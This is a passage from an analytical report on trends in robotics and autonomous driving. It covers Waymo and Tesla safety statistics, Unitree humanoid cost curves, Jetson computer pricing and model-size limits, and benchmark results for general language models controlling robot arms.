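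Other companies' results are no steadier. Amazon's Zoox went 177,602 miles per disengagement in 2023 and 60,682 in 2025. Nuro's figure fell from 2,044 miles to 646 in one year. Cruise led in 2022 with nine disengagements in 863,000 miles, or nearly 96,000 miles each. Edge AI and Vision Alliance's *Autonomous Vehicles Will Soon Be Safer Than Humans, and Some Already Are* described that rate as almost half as safe as a human driver. With only nine events, the true figure could have been anywhere from about 50,000 to 210,000 miles. In October 2023 Cruise ended its driverless operations after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path.

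*California DMV Disengagement Stats Are In* (2022), an analysis by the market research firm IDTechEx, found that the performance of the top three companies more than doubled every year from 2015 until 2021, when growth slowed to 1.5 times. Choosing the best performers again each year makes progress look smoother, because a company whose figures collapse can drop out of the group. Studies of the whole dataset disagree even on the direction of the trend. *Areas of Improvement for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) describes one that found fewer disengagements as companies accumulated miles, and notes that this finding contradicts an earlier study of the first reports.

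Takeovers are also a poor proxy for crashes. In the reports up to January 2017, there was one accident for every 178 disengagements. Waymo used a better method in its 2020 paper. It simulated what would have happened if the safety driver had not intervened, and counted the cases that would have ended in contact. This helps distinguish takeovers that prevented a collision from those made out of caution, though the result depends on how realistically other road users react in the simulation.

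### Tesla and the time horizon

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) is a driver-assistance system that steers, accelerates and brakes while the car's owner supervises. METR, a research organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, has estimated how fast FSD is improving. METR is best known for the time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that an AI system completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. In July 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* extended this measure from software to several other fields, including driving.

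METR took its driving data from the Tesla FSD Tracker, a website that combines surveys with records from two third-party apps. It discarded software versions with few city or highway miles, gave the two kinds of road equal weight, and calculated the mean distance between disengagements. It converted distance to time by assuming speeds of 30 miles an hour in cities and 60 on highways. It then treated an hour of driving without a disengagement as success at an hour-long task.

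If disengagements occur at a constant rate, with an average of m hours between them, the probability of driving for t hours without one is

P(t) = e^(−t / m)

This equals 50% when t = m × ln 2, or about 0.69 × m. Suppose a car averages 200 miles between disengagements, half in cities and half on highways. The car takes 5 hours to drive that distance, so its 50% time horizon is about 3.5 hours. The same formula gives a 99% time horizon of 3 minutes.

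METR found that FSD's time horizon had grown by about 0.6 doublings a year, or one doubling every 20 months. Time horizons for software, mathematics and science questions were doubling every 2 to 6 months. A thousandfold improvement takes about ten doublings, so

10 / 0.6 ≈ 17 years

At that rate, the car in the example would take about 17 years to go from 200 miles between disengagements to 200,000. The same improvement would take between 20 months and 5 years at the rates for software and reasoning.

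The 17-year estimate is extrapolated from a short, noisy series. At 0.4 doublings a year it would be 25 years, and at 0.8 about 12. The data come from volunteers, and METR warns that these drivers may use FSD only where they know it works. The trend will understate the improvement if growing trust leads them to use FSD on harder roads, and overstate it if they learn to avoid the places where it fails.

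Time horizons for driving and software are also less comparable than their shared unit suggests. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR's page of current measurements, defines a task as a coherent piece of work that people could not easily split into independent parts. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems in a row count as a one-hour task done a thousand times. By that standard, ten hours of driving is closer to a short task repeated many times than to a ten-hour task. FSD's time horizon therefore measures reliability, while the software figure also reflects the ability to carry out longer and harder projects. Software time horizons have also grown beyond what METR's test can reliably measure, since METR now considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable.

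METR's estimate covers customers' Teslas with a supervising driver, so it does not measure how often a driverless Tesla would crash. It also does not apply to the whole industry. METR thinks Waymo is probably far ahead of Tesla, but Waymo does not publish the data needed to calculate a comparable time horizon.

### How Waymo compares with human drivers

Crashes are a better measure than takeovers for a service without safety drivers. Waymo publishes its driverless mileage and regularly updates a comparison with human drivers. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) points out that such comparisons are possible only for operators that publish their mileage, which leaves out most of Waymo's competitors.

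Waymo takes its own crashes from reports that US regulators require, and counts all of them, whoever was at fault. The human figures come from police records and traffic estimates for the same counties, restricted to passenger vehicles on ordinary streets. Crash rates vary within a city, so Waymo weights the human rates toward the areas where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury figures to allow for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police.

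Through June 2026, the results were as follows.

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |

Without the correction for unreported crashes, the human injury rate would be about 2.6 per million miles, and Waymo's would still be 74% lower. The airbag comparison, which includes no such correction, also shows an 82% lower rate for Waymo.

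Another possible bias is that many Waymo cars drive empty, which leaves fewer people to injure. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), an independent study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, found that the car was empty in 31 of 64 crashes. Of those 31 crashes, 81% caused only property damage, compared with 55% when the car was occupied. Airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, so empty cars cannot account for the airbag result.

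Teoh and his co-authors instead read the descriptions of crashes between 2021 and 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. Waymo had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, a rate 68% lower than that of human drivers. Because the number of crashes is small, the estimated reduction ranges from 60% to 75%. Their judgements were subjective, but they counted doubtful cases against Waymo.

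The two analyses agree much less about individual cities. In San Francisco, Waymo calculates that its cars have 90% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, while Teoh and colleagues found 35% fewer crashes of all kinds. Part of the reason is that they use different comparison groups. Waymo's weighted human injury rate for the city is 6.71 per million miles, whereas the institute's rate for the whole urban area is 1.27. Unreported crashes explain only a small part of that difference. The conclusion that Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers is robust, but the exact percentage depends on which drivers and streets are used for comparison.

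Both comparisons include drunk, tired and distracted drivers. A sober, attentive driver would be a harder standard, but nobody knows how many miles such drivers cover. Insurance data are a partial substitute. In 25 million miles, Waymo's cars led to 92% fewer bodily injury claims than the average human-driven vehicle and 90% fewer than recent human-driven models, which have better safety equipment.

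### Whether the crash rate is still falling

A crash rate far below the human one may be improving or may just have stayed low. Waymo's headline percentages have hardly changed. Its first large comparison, over 7.1 million miles, found 80% fewer injury crashes, according to *Where ADS Crashes Differ*. The figure was 81% at 127 million miles, a total that CleanTechnica's *Waymo Safety Hub Update Features Data From 127 Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2025) dates to September 2025. It was 82% at 170 million miles, at 220 million (Waymo's *From the road*, 2026) and at 271 million.

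Waymo's crash rate fell from 20% of the human rate to 18% as its mileage grew from 7.1 million to 271 million. That is a little over five doublings, so the rate fell roughly 2% per doubling. On an experience curve like that of solar panels, whose cost fell 20% per doubling, it would have fallen to about 6% of the human rate. The earliest comparison used a less refined human benchmark, so even the 2% is uncertain.

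These totals mix old miles with new ones and could hide a recent improvement. Subtracting the totals in each edition of Waymo's analysis from those in the next gives approximate rates for separate periods.

| Period | Driverless miles | Injury crashes per million miles | Human injury benchmark | Airbag crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Through September 2025 (Waymo) | 127 million | 0.74 | 3.97 | 0.31 |
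| October to December 2025 (Waymo) | 44 million | 0.64 | 3.71 | 0.21 |
| January to June 2026 (Waymo) | 101 million | 0.61 | 3.55 | 0.32 |

The injury rate fell by 18% from the first period to the last, but the human benchmark also fell, by 11%, apparently because more of the new miles were in places where people crash less. The remaining decline is small, and even the full 18% could easily be chance, since it is based on 94 crashes in the first period and 61 in the last. The airbag rate did not fall. The subtraction is only approximate, because Waymo sometimes revises its methods and because the last period includes all of its Atlanta miles, which the earlier editions did not cover.

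Serious crashes seem to show a clearer improvement, with the reduction growing from 90% to 92% and then 95%. Waymo's percentages imply the same total of three such crashes in each edition, so the reduction grew because mileage increased while no new serious crashes were counted. This is encouraging, but Waymo counts a crash as serious only after obtaining the police report, and some recent reports may still be missing. With three crashes where human drivers would have had about 58, the true reduction could be anywhere between 85% and 99%.

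Some evidence suggests that Waymo's cars improved in earlier years. Teoh and colleagues found that their rate of crashes worth reporting fell from 1.75 per million miles in 2023 to 1.18 in 2024, while the human rate barely changed. But the 2023 rate is based on only 16 crashes, and a drop of this size could be due to chance. They conclude that Waymo has stayed about as safe while changing its software and entering new areas, not that it has become steadily safer.

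*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) looked for a trend in the incident rate across all companies testing self-driving cars in California between December 2020 and November 2024. It found 1.67 incidents per million miles and a slight decline in the rate that was not statistically significant. The incidents came from several states and included near misses, while the miles came only from California, so the study could easily have missed a real improvement.

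One reason for the flat rate is that Waymo cannot prevent every crash by driving better. Nearly half of its injury crashes, 88 of about 183, are rear-end collisions. Waymo has 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections than human drivers do, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes. In the institute's data, its cars hardly ever ran into the vehicle ahead, but other drivers ran into them from behind 13 times. The crash rate therefore has something like the floor in a scaling law, and this floor depends largely on how other people drive. Better software can still lower it, for example by making the cars brake less abruptly.

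Waymo's choices about where and when to drive may matter as much. The company could report fewer crashes by driving only on the quietest streets, or it could use each software improvement to enter more difficult places. The human benchmark adjusts for location but not for time of day, so it would miss some of this effect. The crash rate can therefore stay flat while the software keeps improving. A flat rate also means that the public crash record doesn't show smooth curves like those in Waymo's model-scaling study.

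In June 2025, US regulators amended the order that requires companies to report crashes (Waymo 2025, release notes). The new order excludes many minor scrapes, so the total number of reports could fall even if driving doesn't improve. Companies must still report all injuries and airbag deployments, so those counts are better for comparing crashes before and after the change.

### What 271 million miles can prove

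In 2016, Kalra and Paddock calculated in *Driving to Safety*, a study for the RAND Corporation, how far self-driving cars would have to travel to demonstrate their safety. Americans then had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the 3/n rule, the distance without a death that would show at least equal safety with 95% confidence is

3 / (1.09 per 100 million miles) ≈ 275 million miles

In 2016 this seemed an impossible distance for a test fleet. Waymo's cars have now driven almost exactly that far, but that does not settle the question, because the calculation assumes that nobody dies, and each death raises the distance required. Even without a death, driving that far would show only that the cars are no worse than human drivers. Measuring their death rate to within about 20% would require data on nearly 100 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles to collect if the cars were as dangerous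 as human drivers.

The rate of fatal crashes in Waymo's cities is a better comparison for city streets than the national death rate. In the institute's data, human drivers in those cities were involved in about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, not counting freeways. At that rate, they would be involved in about six fatal crashes over 271 million miles. To show a lower rate with 95% confidence, Waymo could have been involved in at most one over the same distance, including crashes that other drivers caused. The company does not publish a separate comparison for deaths because it considers its mileage too small for a statistically significant result.

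Injury crashes are common enough that Waymo has driven more than enough miles to compare its rate with that of human drivers. Waymo had about 183 injury crashes, while human drivers would have had about 1,020 over the same distance, a difference far too large to be chance. The same mileage provides very little evidence about the rarest crashes.

RAND's calculation also assumes that the car stays the same. Waymo's total combines every version of its software and several vehicle models since the service began, and the company says splitting it up would leave too few miles for firm conclusions. If an update introduced a rare fault, the cars could drive tens of millions of miles before it appeared in the crash statistics. Waymo therefore uses simulations, tests and a written safety case to decide whether a new version is ready, and later checks that decision against the crash record.

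### Growth of the service

The amount of driving has grown much faster than any measure of its quality has improved. Waymo drove about 40 million driverless miles in 2024 and about 120 million in 2025, and by March 2026 it was driving more than 4 million a week. Our World in Data's *Track driverless taxi usage in California* shows passenger travel in the state growing from under half a million miles a month in mid-2024 to nearly five million in September 2025.

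Even the growth in Waymo's weekly rides was hard to extrapolate. eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out* noted that rides had risen from 10,000 a week in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025, doubling about every five months, and calculated that Waymo could reach a million by early 2026 if that pace continued. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) put the figure at a little more than half a million in November 2026, which means rides had roughly doubled in 19 months.

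Growth in service is weak evidence of technical progress because it also depends on the number of cars, the money to buy them, customers and permits. In November 2025, California approved a larger operating area and a new vehicle for Waymo, according to a letter from Waymo to the state's utilities commission. That approval meant the company could expand without any change in its crash rate. Many of the miles are also driven without passengers. A briefing for the California State Assembly reports that passengers were on board for 32.3 million of the 61.5 million miles that Waymo drove in the state from 2023 to September 2025.

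### What happened on freeways

All of Waymo's published comparisons exclude freeways, because its cars have not yet driven enough miles on them. Freeways have no traffic lights and few pedestrians, which makes some of the driving easier, but speeds are higher and a stopped car is much more dangerous. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviewed 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In one, an SUV entering a freeway tried to drive around a Waymo and hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below.

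On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Fortune reported that several had driven into a section closed for construction, and that one had tried to drive around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said there were no collisions or injuries. It then suspended driverless freeway rides nationwide, for the second time that year, but continued service on city streets. By the end of the month it had also issued two safety recalls, one of which still had no fix, according to Carscoops in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026).

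None of this would have changed the crash rates in the tables above, even if they had included freeways, because nobody crashed. Crash statistics also miss other failures, such as the Waymo that blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin in March 2026. A regulator may reasonably stop a service over a mistake that has not yet hurt anyone, and the whole fleet can share that mistake because all the cars run much the same software, whereas a human driver who misreads a road closure does not cause thousands of others to do the same.

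The cars had driven more than 200 million miles on city streets but were not prepared for a closed freeway where police officers were directing traffic. Forecasts of Waymo's safety on freeways, in snow or in another country should each use a separate data series with its own human benchmark, even though each series will have far fewer miles. Adding those miles to the existing total would hide problems, because Waymo drives 4 million city miles a week and even a high crash rate on a few thousand new miles would barely change the average.

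## Cost and performance trends in robot hardware

Waymo expanded its service much faster than it reduced its crash rate. Cheaper hardware could let other robots spread in the same way, whether or not they become more capable. The most striking case of falling prices is the humanoids of Unitree, a Chinese company whose machines several of the experiments above used. Their average price fell 72%, from 593,400 yuan (about $86,000) in 2023 to 166,400 yuan ($24,000) in 2025, according to Gasgoo's *Unitree Wins IPO Approval as Robot Makers Face Tougher Profit Challenges*, but very little of that drop came from cheaper production.

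### Where Unitree's price cuts came from

Unitree had to publish its costs to sell shares to the public. The table uses saranormous's (2026) unofficial English translation of the company's March 2026 prospectus and shows total production costs divided by the number of humanoids sold.

| Period | Humanoids sold | Average price (yuan) | Average production cost (yuan) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 5 | 593,400 | 73,200 |
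| 2024 | 410 | 260,700 | 82,300 |
| January to September 2025 | 3,551 | 167,600 | 62,200 |

From the first period to the last, the price of Unitree's humanoids fell by about 426,000 yuan and their production cost by 11,000. Unitree warns that the five robots sold in 2023 are not comparable with later ones, because humanoids were scarce then and buyers paid high prices. Even from 2024 to 2025, lower production costs account for only about a fifth of the price cut.

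Part of that fifth came from making smaller robots. The robots sold in 2023 were full-size H1s, whereas most later buyers chose the mid-size G1, which Unitree launched in May 2024. The prospectus doesn't give sales by model, so nobody outside the company can calculate how much the cost of any one model fell.

Most of the remaining price cut came out of Unitree's profit on each robot. The company lowered prices in 2025 to strengthen its market position, and in June 2026 it cut the starting price of its small R1 from 39,900 to 29,900 yuan (Xinhua, *Unitree makes humanoid robots more affordable*, 2026). A rival, Noetix, sells a two-legged robot for 9,998 yuan. An industry insider told the Chinese magazine 凤凰周刊 (Phoenix Weekly) that 40% to 50% of such price cuts comes from cheaper Chinese parts, and the rest from makers charging less to win users and data (*机器人“价格战”，快要打不动了*, 2026).

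Unitree can afford this, since its humanoids still had a gross margin (the share of the price left after production costs) of 63% in 2025. Its overall margin fell by another 5.7 percentage points in the first nine months of 2026, according to Gasgoo's *Unitree's First Post-IPO Earnings* (2026). Its competitor UBTech lost 339 million yuan in the first half of 2026 despite a gross margin of 44.7%. Yicai Global's *Chinese Robot Makers’ Profits Remain Under Pressure in First Half* (2026) attributes the industry's losses to research spending. Investors are therefore paying for much of the development, and prices would probably have to rise if they stopped.

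Makers' statements about their costs need careful reading. Unitree's founder, Wang Xingxing, has said that the R1's materials cost less than 40,000 yuan and that the company still earns a margin of about 40%. At a price of 29,900 yuan, that margin leaves about 18,000 yuan for all production costs, so both statements can be true only if the materials cost far less than 40,000 yuan or the margin refers to a more expensive version. Another maker, EngineAI, puts the cost of a humanoid that can do practical work below 100,000 yuan, according to TechNode's *ENGINEAI says general-purpose humanoid robot costs have fallen below RMB100,000* (2026).

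Industrial robots became more expensive over the same period. Phoenix Weekly reports that Chinese makers such as Inovance and Efort raised prices by 5% to 15% in 2026. These increases are compatible with the experience curve, which ties cost reductions to doublings of cumulative output. If an established industry produces a tenth of its past total each year, it needs ten years to double that total. At a learning rate of 20%, its costs fall by only about 2% a year, and higher material prices can easily outweigh that.

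### What different learning rates would predict

Unitree's four-legged robots are better suited to measuring a learning rate, because the company has sold far more of them. Their average production cost fell from 22,300 yuan in 2022 to 12,100 in the first nine months of 2025. Cumulative sales, counted from the start of 2022, grew from 2,403 to 30,606, which is 3.67 doublings. The learning rate is then

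1 − (12,100 / 22,300)^(1 / 3.67) ≈ 15%

However, Unitree launched its first commercial model in 2017. If it had already sold 5,000 robots before 2022, the same costs would imply only 2.3 doublings and a learning rate of 24%. Using full-year figures for 2025 also lowers the 15% estimate to 13%, because the margin that 郑 (2026) reports in *宇树科技 IPO路演 募资近半投向“大脑”研发* implies an average cost of about 13,100 yuan. The company probably sold more of its large industrial models in the last quarter, and this change in product mix would look like slower learning.

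For humanoids, the same method can give a projection. Unitree had made 4,255 by September 2025, at an average cost of 62,200 yuan in the last nine months. It had made about 18,000 by August 2026, according to Gasgoo's *Unitree Robotics rolls out around 18,000 humanoid robots to date* (2026). With a learning rate r, the cost after X robots would be

cost = 62,200 × (1 − r)^(log₂(X / 4,255))

| Learning rate | Cost after 18,000 robots (yuan) | Cost after 1 million robots (yuan) |
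|---|---|---|
| 10% | 49,900 | 27,100 |
| 20% | 39,100 | 10,700 |
| 30% | 29,600 | 3,700 |

The highest projection is 1.7 times the lowest after 18,000 robots and more than seven times the lowest after a million. The lower figures also look doubtful when compared with the price of parts. Twenty precision gearboxes of a common type would cost about 11,500 yuan at one Chinese supplier's average price for 2025, more than the whole robot in the 20% projection. A robot that cheap is possible only if such parts also become much cheaper or designers find a way to do without them.

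Unitree's record so far is not enough to show which rate is right. The company made nine humanoids in 2023 and had made 4,255 by September 2025. Its cumulative output therefore doubled nearly nine times, while the average cost fell by 15%, or less than 2% per doubling. This understates the learning rate, because the humanoids share components with Unitree's four-legged robots. Unitree had made thousands of those before its first humanoid, so the shared parts were already well along their learning curve.

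A curve for small humanoids may also be a poor guide to large ones. UBTech sold 921 full-size humanoids in the first half of 2026, according to Gasgoo's *UBTech Reports 1.27 Billion Yuan in First-Half Revenue* (2026), so makers of large robots are accumulating experience much more slowly than makers of small ones.

### Which parts are getting cheaper

Materials made up 80% of Unitree's production costs in the first nine months of 2025 and assembly labour only 8%, so further cost reductions depend mainly on parts rather than faster assembly. Mechanical components accounted for nearly half of the spending on materials, and electronics for a quarter.

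Robot makers buy many of their batteries, cameras and microcontrollers (simple control chips) from companies that mainly serve other industries. VerWey's *Physical AI* names CATL for batteries, Sony for cameras and NXP for microcontrollers. It reports that cameras and depth sensors have become better and cheaper and that batteries store more energy, but gives no rates. Costs fall mostly because of the production of cars, phones and other goods. Doubling the number of robots would barely change cumulative battery output, so a robot maker cannot make battery costs fall faster by selling more robots. It also has little influence over a supplier that decides to serve larger customers first.

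Unitree makes its own lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. The company earned a gross margin of about 60% on the components it sold, including lidar and robot arms, so their prices could fall a long way even if they cost just as much to make.

Gearboxes have the clearest price series. Motors spin fast but with little force, so a gearbox at each joint trades speed for force. Phoenix Weekly reports that the Chinese supplier Laifual charged an average of 802 yuan for a harmonic gearbox, a compact and precise type, in 2023 and 573 yuan in 2025. The price fell about 15% a year, although two years are too few to establish a trend. Another Chinese supplier, Leaderdrive, charges about 1,320 yuan for a model that costs 3,000 to 4,000 yuan from Japan's Harmonic Drive.

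A robot maker that switches from a Japanese gearbox to a Chinese one pays less than half as much for the part, but it can make that switch only once. In China, Chinese suppliers already provide more than 85% of two common types of robot motor and 60% to 70% of harmonic gearboxes. Phoenix Weekly concludes that the savings from switching suppliers are nearly exhausted. A forecaster who fits a curve to the past few years of robot prices would therefore assume that these one-time savings will continue.

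Robot hands have also become much cheaper. Liao (2026), in *China's price war cuts humanoid robot hand costs in half*, attributes this to competition and rapid product cycles, but finds that high-precision components have not followed the same trend. Financial analysts cited in *Physical AI* name three parts that suppliers cannot yet mass-produce: touch sensors, sensors that measure force and twisting in every direction, and planetary roller screws, which turn a motor's rotation into a strong, precise push. If Rodney Brooks is right that human-level dexterity needs touch, touch sensors are among the parts it depends on most.

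Robot makers also use different parts, so a supplier may have to produce many variants in batches of hundreds or thousands. It then gains little experience with each one, even if its total output is large. Standard parts would let all makers share one learning curve.

### Costs after the purchase

A cheap robot can be poor value if it wears out quickly. For example, an 85,000-yuan robot that lasted 2,000 working hours would cost 42.50 yuan per hour of work, while a 200,000-yuan robot that lasted 20,000 hours would cost 10 yuan per hour. An adviser who has assessed humanoid makers' supply chains told Phoenix Weekly that consumer models fall far short of industrial ones in reliability, working life and range of tasks.

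Repairs add to the cost of a robot. When a part breaks, engineers have to find out whether it wore out, faced conditions it was not designed for, or had a slight manufacturing defect. VerWey describes this as slow and expensive, and notes that robotics lacks the large service and support businesses that other industries have. Early buyers therefore have to maintain their robots themselves or wait for the manufacturer.

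Electricity is a minor expense by comparison. A humanoid's battery typically holds 2 to 4 kilowatt-hours, so at an assumed $0.15 per kilowatt-hour a full charge costs 30 to 60 cents. If a robot does 40 jobs on a 2-kilowatt-hour charge, each job uses 50 watt-hours of electricity, which cost less than a cent. A robot that draws the same power but works at a third of the speed uses three times as much energy per job, but that energy still costs only about two cents. Charging time matters more. A robot that works for two hours and then charges for one is idle for a third of the day, unless someone swaps its battery.

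### How cheap robots help without being capable

Research and education brought in 73.6% of Unitree's humanoid revenue in the first nine months of 2025, commercial uses such as exhibitions and shopping centres 17.4%, and industry 9%. Unitree's robots can do backflips and martial arts, but the company acknowledges in its prospectus that it had not yet used its general AI models at scale in its products. Cheaper motors make such robots more affordable but do not help them recognise unfamiliar objects or recover from a failed grasp.

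Cheap robots can still speed up research. A laboratory can now buy seven basic G1s for the average price of one Unitree humanoid in 2023. If each could run 850 trials a day, as the AutoEval station did with its drawer, seven robots would finish 3,000 trials in about half a day, while one would take three and a half days. The laboratory could also let its robots fall more often, or send them to several buildings to collect more varied data. It would still need people, or a well-designed test station, to reset the scenes.

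So far, Unitree's output of robots has grown much faster than its known use of robot data. In September 2026 it released WLA-1.0, a 6-billion-parameter model reportedly trained on about 2,500 hours of real-world data. That is equivalent to a little over eight minutes for each of the 18,000 humanoids it had made by August. Customers own most of these robots and would have to agree to share recordings, and many of the robots never perform a task worth recording.

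### Robot computers and the 2026 memory shortage

People expect a Moore's-law-style trend more readily from processors than from other robot parts. Nvidia's Jetson computers, which many robot makers use, have improved quickly. Nvidia says Jetson Thor offers up to 7.5 times the AI computing power of its predecessor, Orin, and 3.5 times the energy efficiency. These are best-case figures, and Thor's rating counts very low-precision 4-bit arithmetic, so a real robot program may gain less.

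Prices for Nvidia's Jetson robot computers rose in 2026, even though the hardware had not changed. Nvidia sold Jetson developer kits at a discount until 11 January, as Su announced in *Robots' Holiday Wishes Come True*. By July it had raised the price of every Jetson product, according to Notebookcheck's *Nvidia quietly increases Jetson prices by up to 101%*.

| Jetson module | Previous price | Price in July 2026 | Increase |
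|---|---|---|---|
| T5000 (Thor) | $2,999 | $4,999 | 67% |
| AGX Orin, 64 GB of memory | $1,599 | $2,999 | 88% |
| AGX Orin, 32 GB | $899 | $1,799 | 100% |
| Orin NX, 16 GB | $599 | $999 | 67% |
| Orin NX, 8 GB | $399 | $649 | 63% |
| Orin Nano, 8 GB | $299 | $399 | 33% |
| Orin Nano, 4 GB | $199 | $349 | 75% |

Nvidia gave no reason for the increases, but the most likely cause is a shortage of memory chips. AI data centres have been buying so much memory that too little is left for other products. In May, Nvidia's *What Edge AI Hardware Options Help Reduce BOM Cost* (2026) had already described memory shortages as raising the cost of this kind of computer. Nvidia also stopped making some older Jetson models early because of the shortage, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia accelerates end of life for some Jetson AI processors*.

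The price increases mostly fit this explanation. The 64-gigabyte Orin went up by $1,400 and the 32-gigabyte version by $900, and the Orin NX shows the same pattern. But the smallest Orin Nano went up by $50 more than the version with twice its memory, so memory cannot be the whole explanation. Nvidia may also have been able to charge more because switching is difficult. In a forum post titled *Nvidia Jetson price increase by up to 100%*, a robot developer called Jetson's software ecosystem the most mature available and worried about the effect on students and large fleets.

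Robot makers have responded by using less memory. Nvidia reports that UBTech and Agile Robots cut their programs' memory use by up to 15 gigabytes, which let them replace the 64-gigabyte Orin with the 32-gigabyte version. Yet the smaller module now lists at $1,799, $200 more than the larger one did before the price increase.

Even at its new price of $5,499, a Thor developer kit offers about 2.7 times as much claimed computing power per dollar as the Orin kit did at its old price of $1,999, down from 4.3 times before the increase. However, developers who need another copy of last year's robot now pay more for it. The T5000 module alone now costs more than Unitree's R1 robot, which sells for about $4,300.

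### How large a model a robot can carry

A robot's computer limits the size of its model in three ways: the model has to fit in memory, respond in time and leave enough power for the motors. To produce an output, an ordinary neural network has to read all its parameters from memory. Even if the arithmetic took no time, one pass through the network would therefore take at least

time per pass = parameters × bytes per parameter / memory bandwidth

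Bandwidth is the amount of data the computer can read per second. Nvidia's T3000, a smaller version of Thor due in early 2027, has 32 gigabytes of memory and a bandwidth of 273 gigabytes per second. The table assumes that each parameter takes one byte.

| Parameters | Memory needed | Shortest time per pass | Fits in 32 GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 4 GB | 15 milliseconds | yes |
| 10 billion | 10 GB | 37 milliseconds | yes |
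| 27 billion | 27 GB | 99 milliseconds | barely |
| 70 billion | 70 GB | 256 milliseconds | no |

A robot that must react ten times a second could therefore use a model of at most about 27 billion parameters, with little memory left for anything else. If the model needs ten passes for each decision, for instance because it generates its reasoning one token at a time, the limit falls to 2.7 billion. Cosmos 3 Edge, which Nvidia designed to run on these computers, has 4 billion parameters.

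Developers can loosen these memory and time limits. Storing each parameter in half a byte instead of one byte doubles the number that fit in memory, but usually reduces accuracy somewhat. Some networks use only a fraction of their parameters in each pass, which saves time but not memory. A policy that plans half a second of movement at once can take longer to compute each plan, but it will react more slowly if a cup starts to slip.

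Adding more computers to a robot soon uses too much power. A Thor computer draws up to 130 watts, so in an hour it can use 6.5% of a 2-kilowatt-hour battery. Ten of them at full power would empty the battery in about an hour and a half, even if the robot never moved. The 552-billion-parameter model behind ScaleVLA would take up 276 gigabytes at half a byte per parameter, more than twice the memory of the largest Thor. A model of that size has to run on a computer elsewhere, connected to the robot over a network.

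## General language models as robot controllers

A language model too large for a robot's own computer can still control the robot over a network. Until recently there was little reason to try, because general models could plan a task but not produce the robot's movements. In 2022, Google's SayCan used a language model to break a job such as cleaning up a spill into steps like fetching a rag, while separate software produced the movements (Williams, 2026, *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*).

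OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September 2026, could produce many of the movements too. *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (2026) tested it on RoboDojo, a set of 42 simulated tasks for a robot with two arms. Astra succeeded in 22.5% of attempts and ranked above all 40 dedicated robot policies on the public leaderboard. The older GPT-5.5 succeeded in 0.9%. Scaling laws for robots could not have predicted this jump, because they describe policies trained on robot data, and Astra is a general model.

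### Three kinds of set-up

*On Agentic Manipulation Policies* (Bagherieh, Appiah Balaji and colleagues, 2026) describes AMP1, a system from Apple that gives a general model camera images, depth measurements and the ability to run Python programs. The model writes a short program that lists where the gripper should be and when. Other software works out the joint movements and rejects any that are too fast or out of reach. After the robot moves, the model receives new images and writes the next program. AMP1 has no ready-made routines for grasping, pushing or placing.

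Nvidia's ASPIRE also uses code, but the model finishes most of its work before the robot starts the job. A coding agent writes a program, runs it, checks the recordings for the cause of each failure, and revises the program until it works. It then saves the successful methods for later tasks. The finished program can run without waiting for the language model, but the model cannot change the plan if something unexpected happens. According to ifeng's *英伟达开源机器人Harness！接入GPT-6 Astra一夜刷爆所有基准* (2026), switching ASPIRE to GPT-6 Astra raised its success rate overnight to 99% on 80 simulated tasks and 100% on nine others. ASPIRE practises the tasks it is tested on, so these scores are not comparable with those of a model attempting a task for the first time.

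Alternatively, the model can output movements directly. In Nvidia's Astranomy study, GPT-6 Astra chose one small gripper movement at a time, then received new images. It could not run code.

In the remaining set-up, the language model supervises a learned robot policy. The robotics company Galbot tested this in *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026). The vision-language-action model π0.5 proposed 50 steps of movement. Astra either let the robot carry out the first few or replaced them with its own short correction.

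### Results on simulated and real arms

The most useful comparison is RoboLab-120, a set of 120 pick-and-place tasks for one simulated arm. The table combines results collected by Bagherieh and colleagues with those from *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026), which tested Astra with two budgets.

| System | Language model in control | Success |
|---|---|---|
| AMP1 | Gemini 4 Argon | 85.6% |
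| AMP1 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 82.8% |
| Astranomy | GPT-6 Astra | 74.8% |
| SenseNova's agent, ten times the standard budget | GPT-6 Astra | 69.2% |
| SenseNova's agent, standard budget | GPT-6 Astra | 57.1% |
| Lakeside, the best dedicated policy | none | 51.0% |
| π0.5 | none | 28.0% |

Astranomy scored 23.8 points above Lakeside. Huxiu's *2027年，不让通用模型控制机器人，不算前沿AI* (2026) reports that Astra reached 66.3% with direct control and 74.8% when it worked through Codex, OpenAI's agent software.

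These scores overstate how well language models would control real robots, mainly because the simulator pauses while the model works out its next action. A system can therefore spend minutes on each decision without losing points. The simulated cameras also provide exact depth and position data, which real ones don't. This data matters less, because AMP1 with Opus 5.5 still succeeded in 75.8% of attempts with ordinary images alone. It moved the camera on the robot's wrist, compared the views and calculated the missing measurements.

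The gap between general language models and dedicated policies applies to unfamiliar tasks, because RoboLab provides no training data for its tasks. A company would normally train a dedicated policy on the job it has to do. GEN-1 reached its 99% success rates after training on about an hour of robot data for each task.

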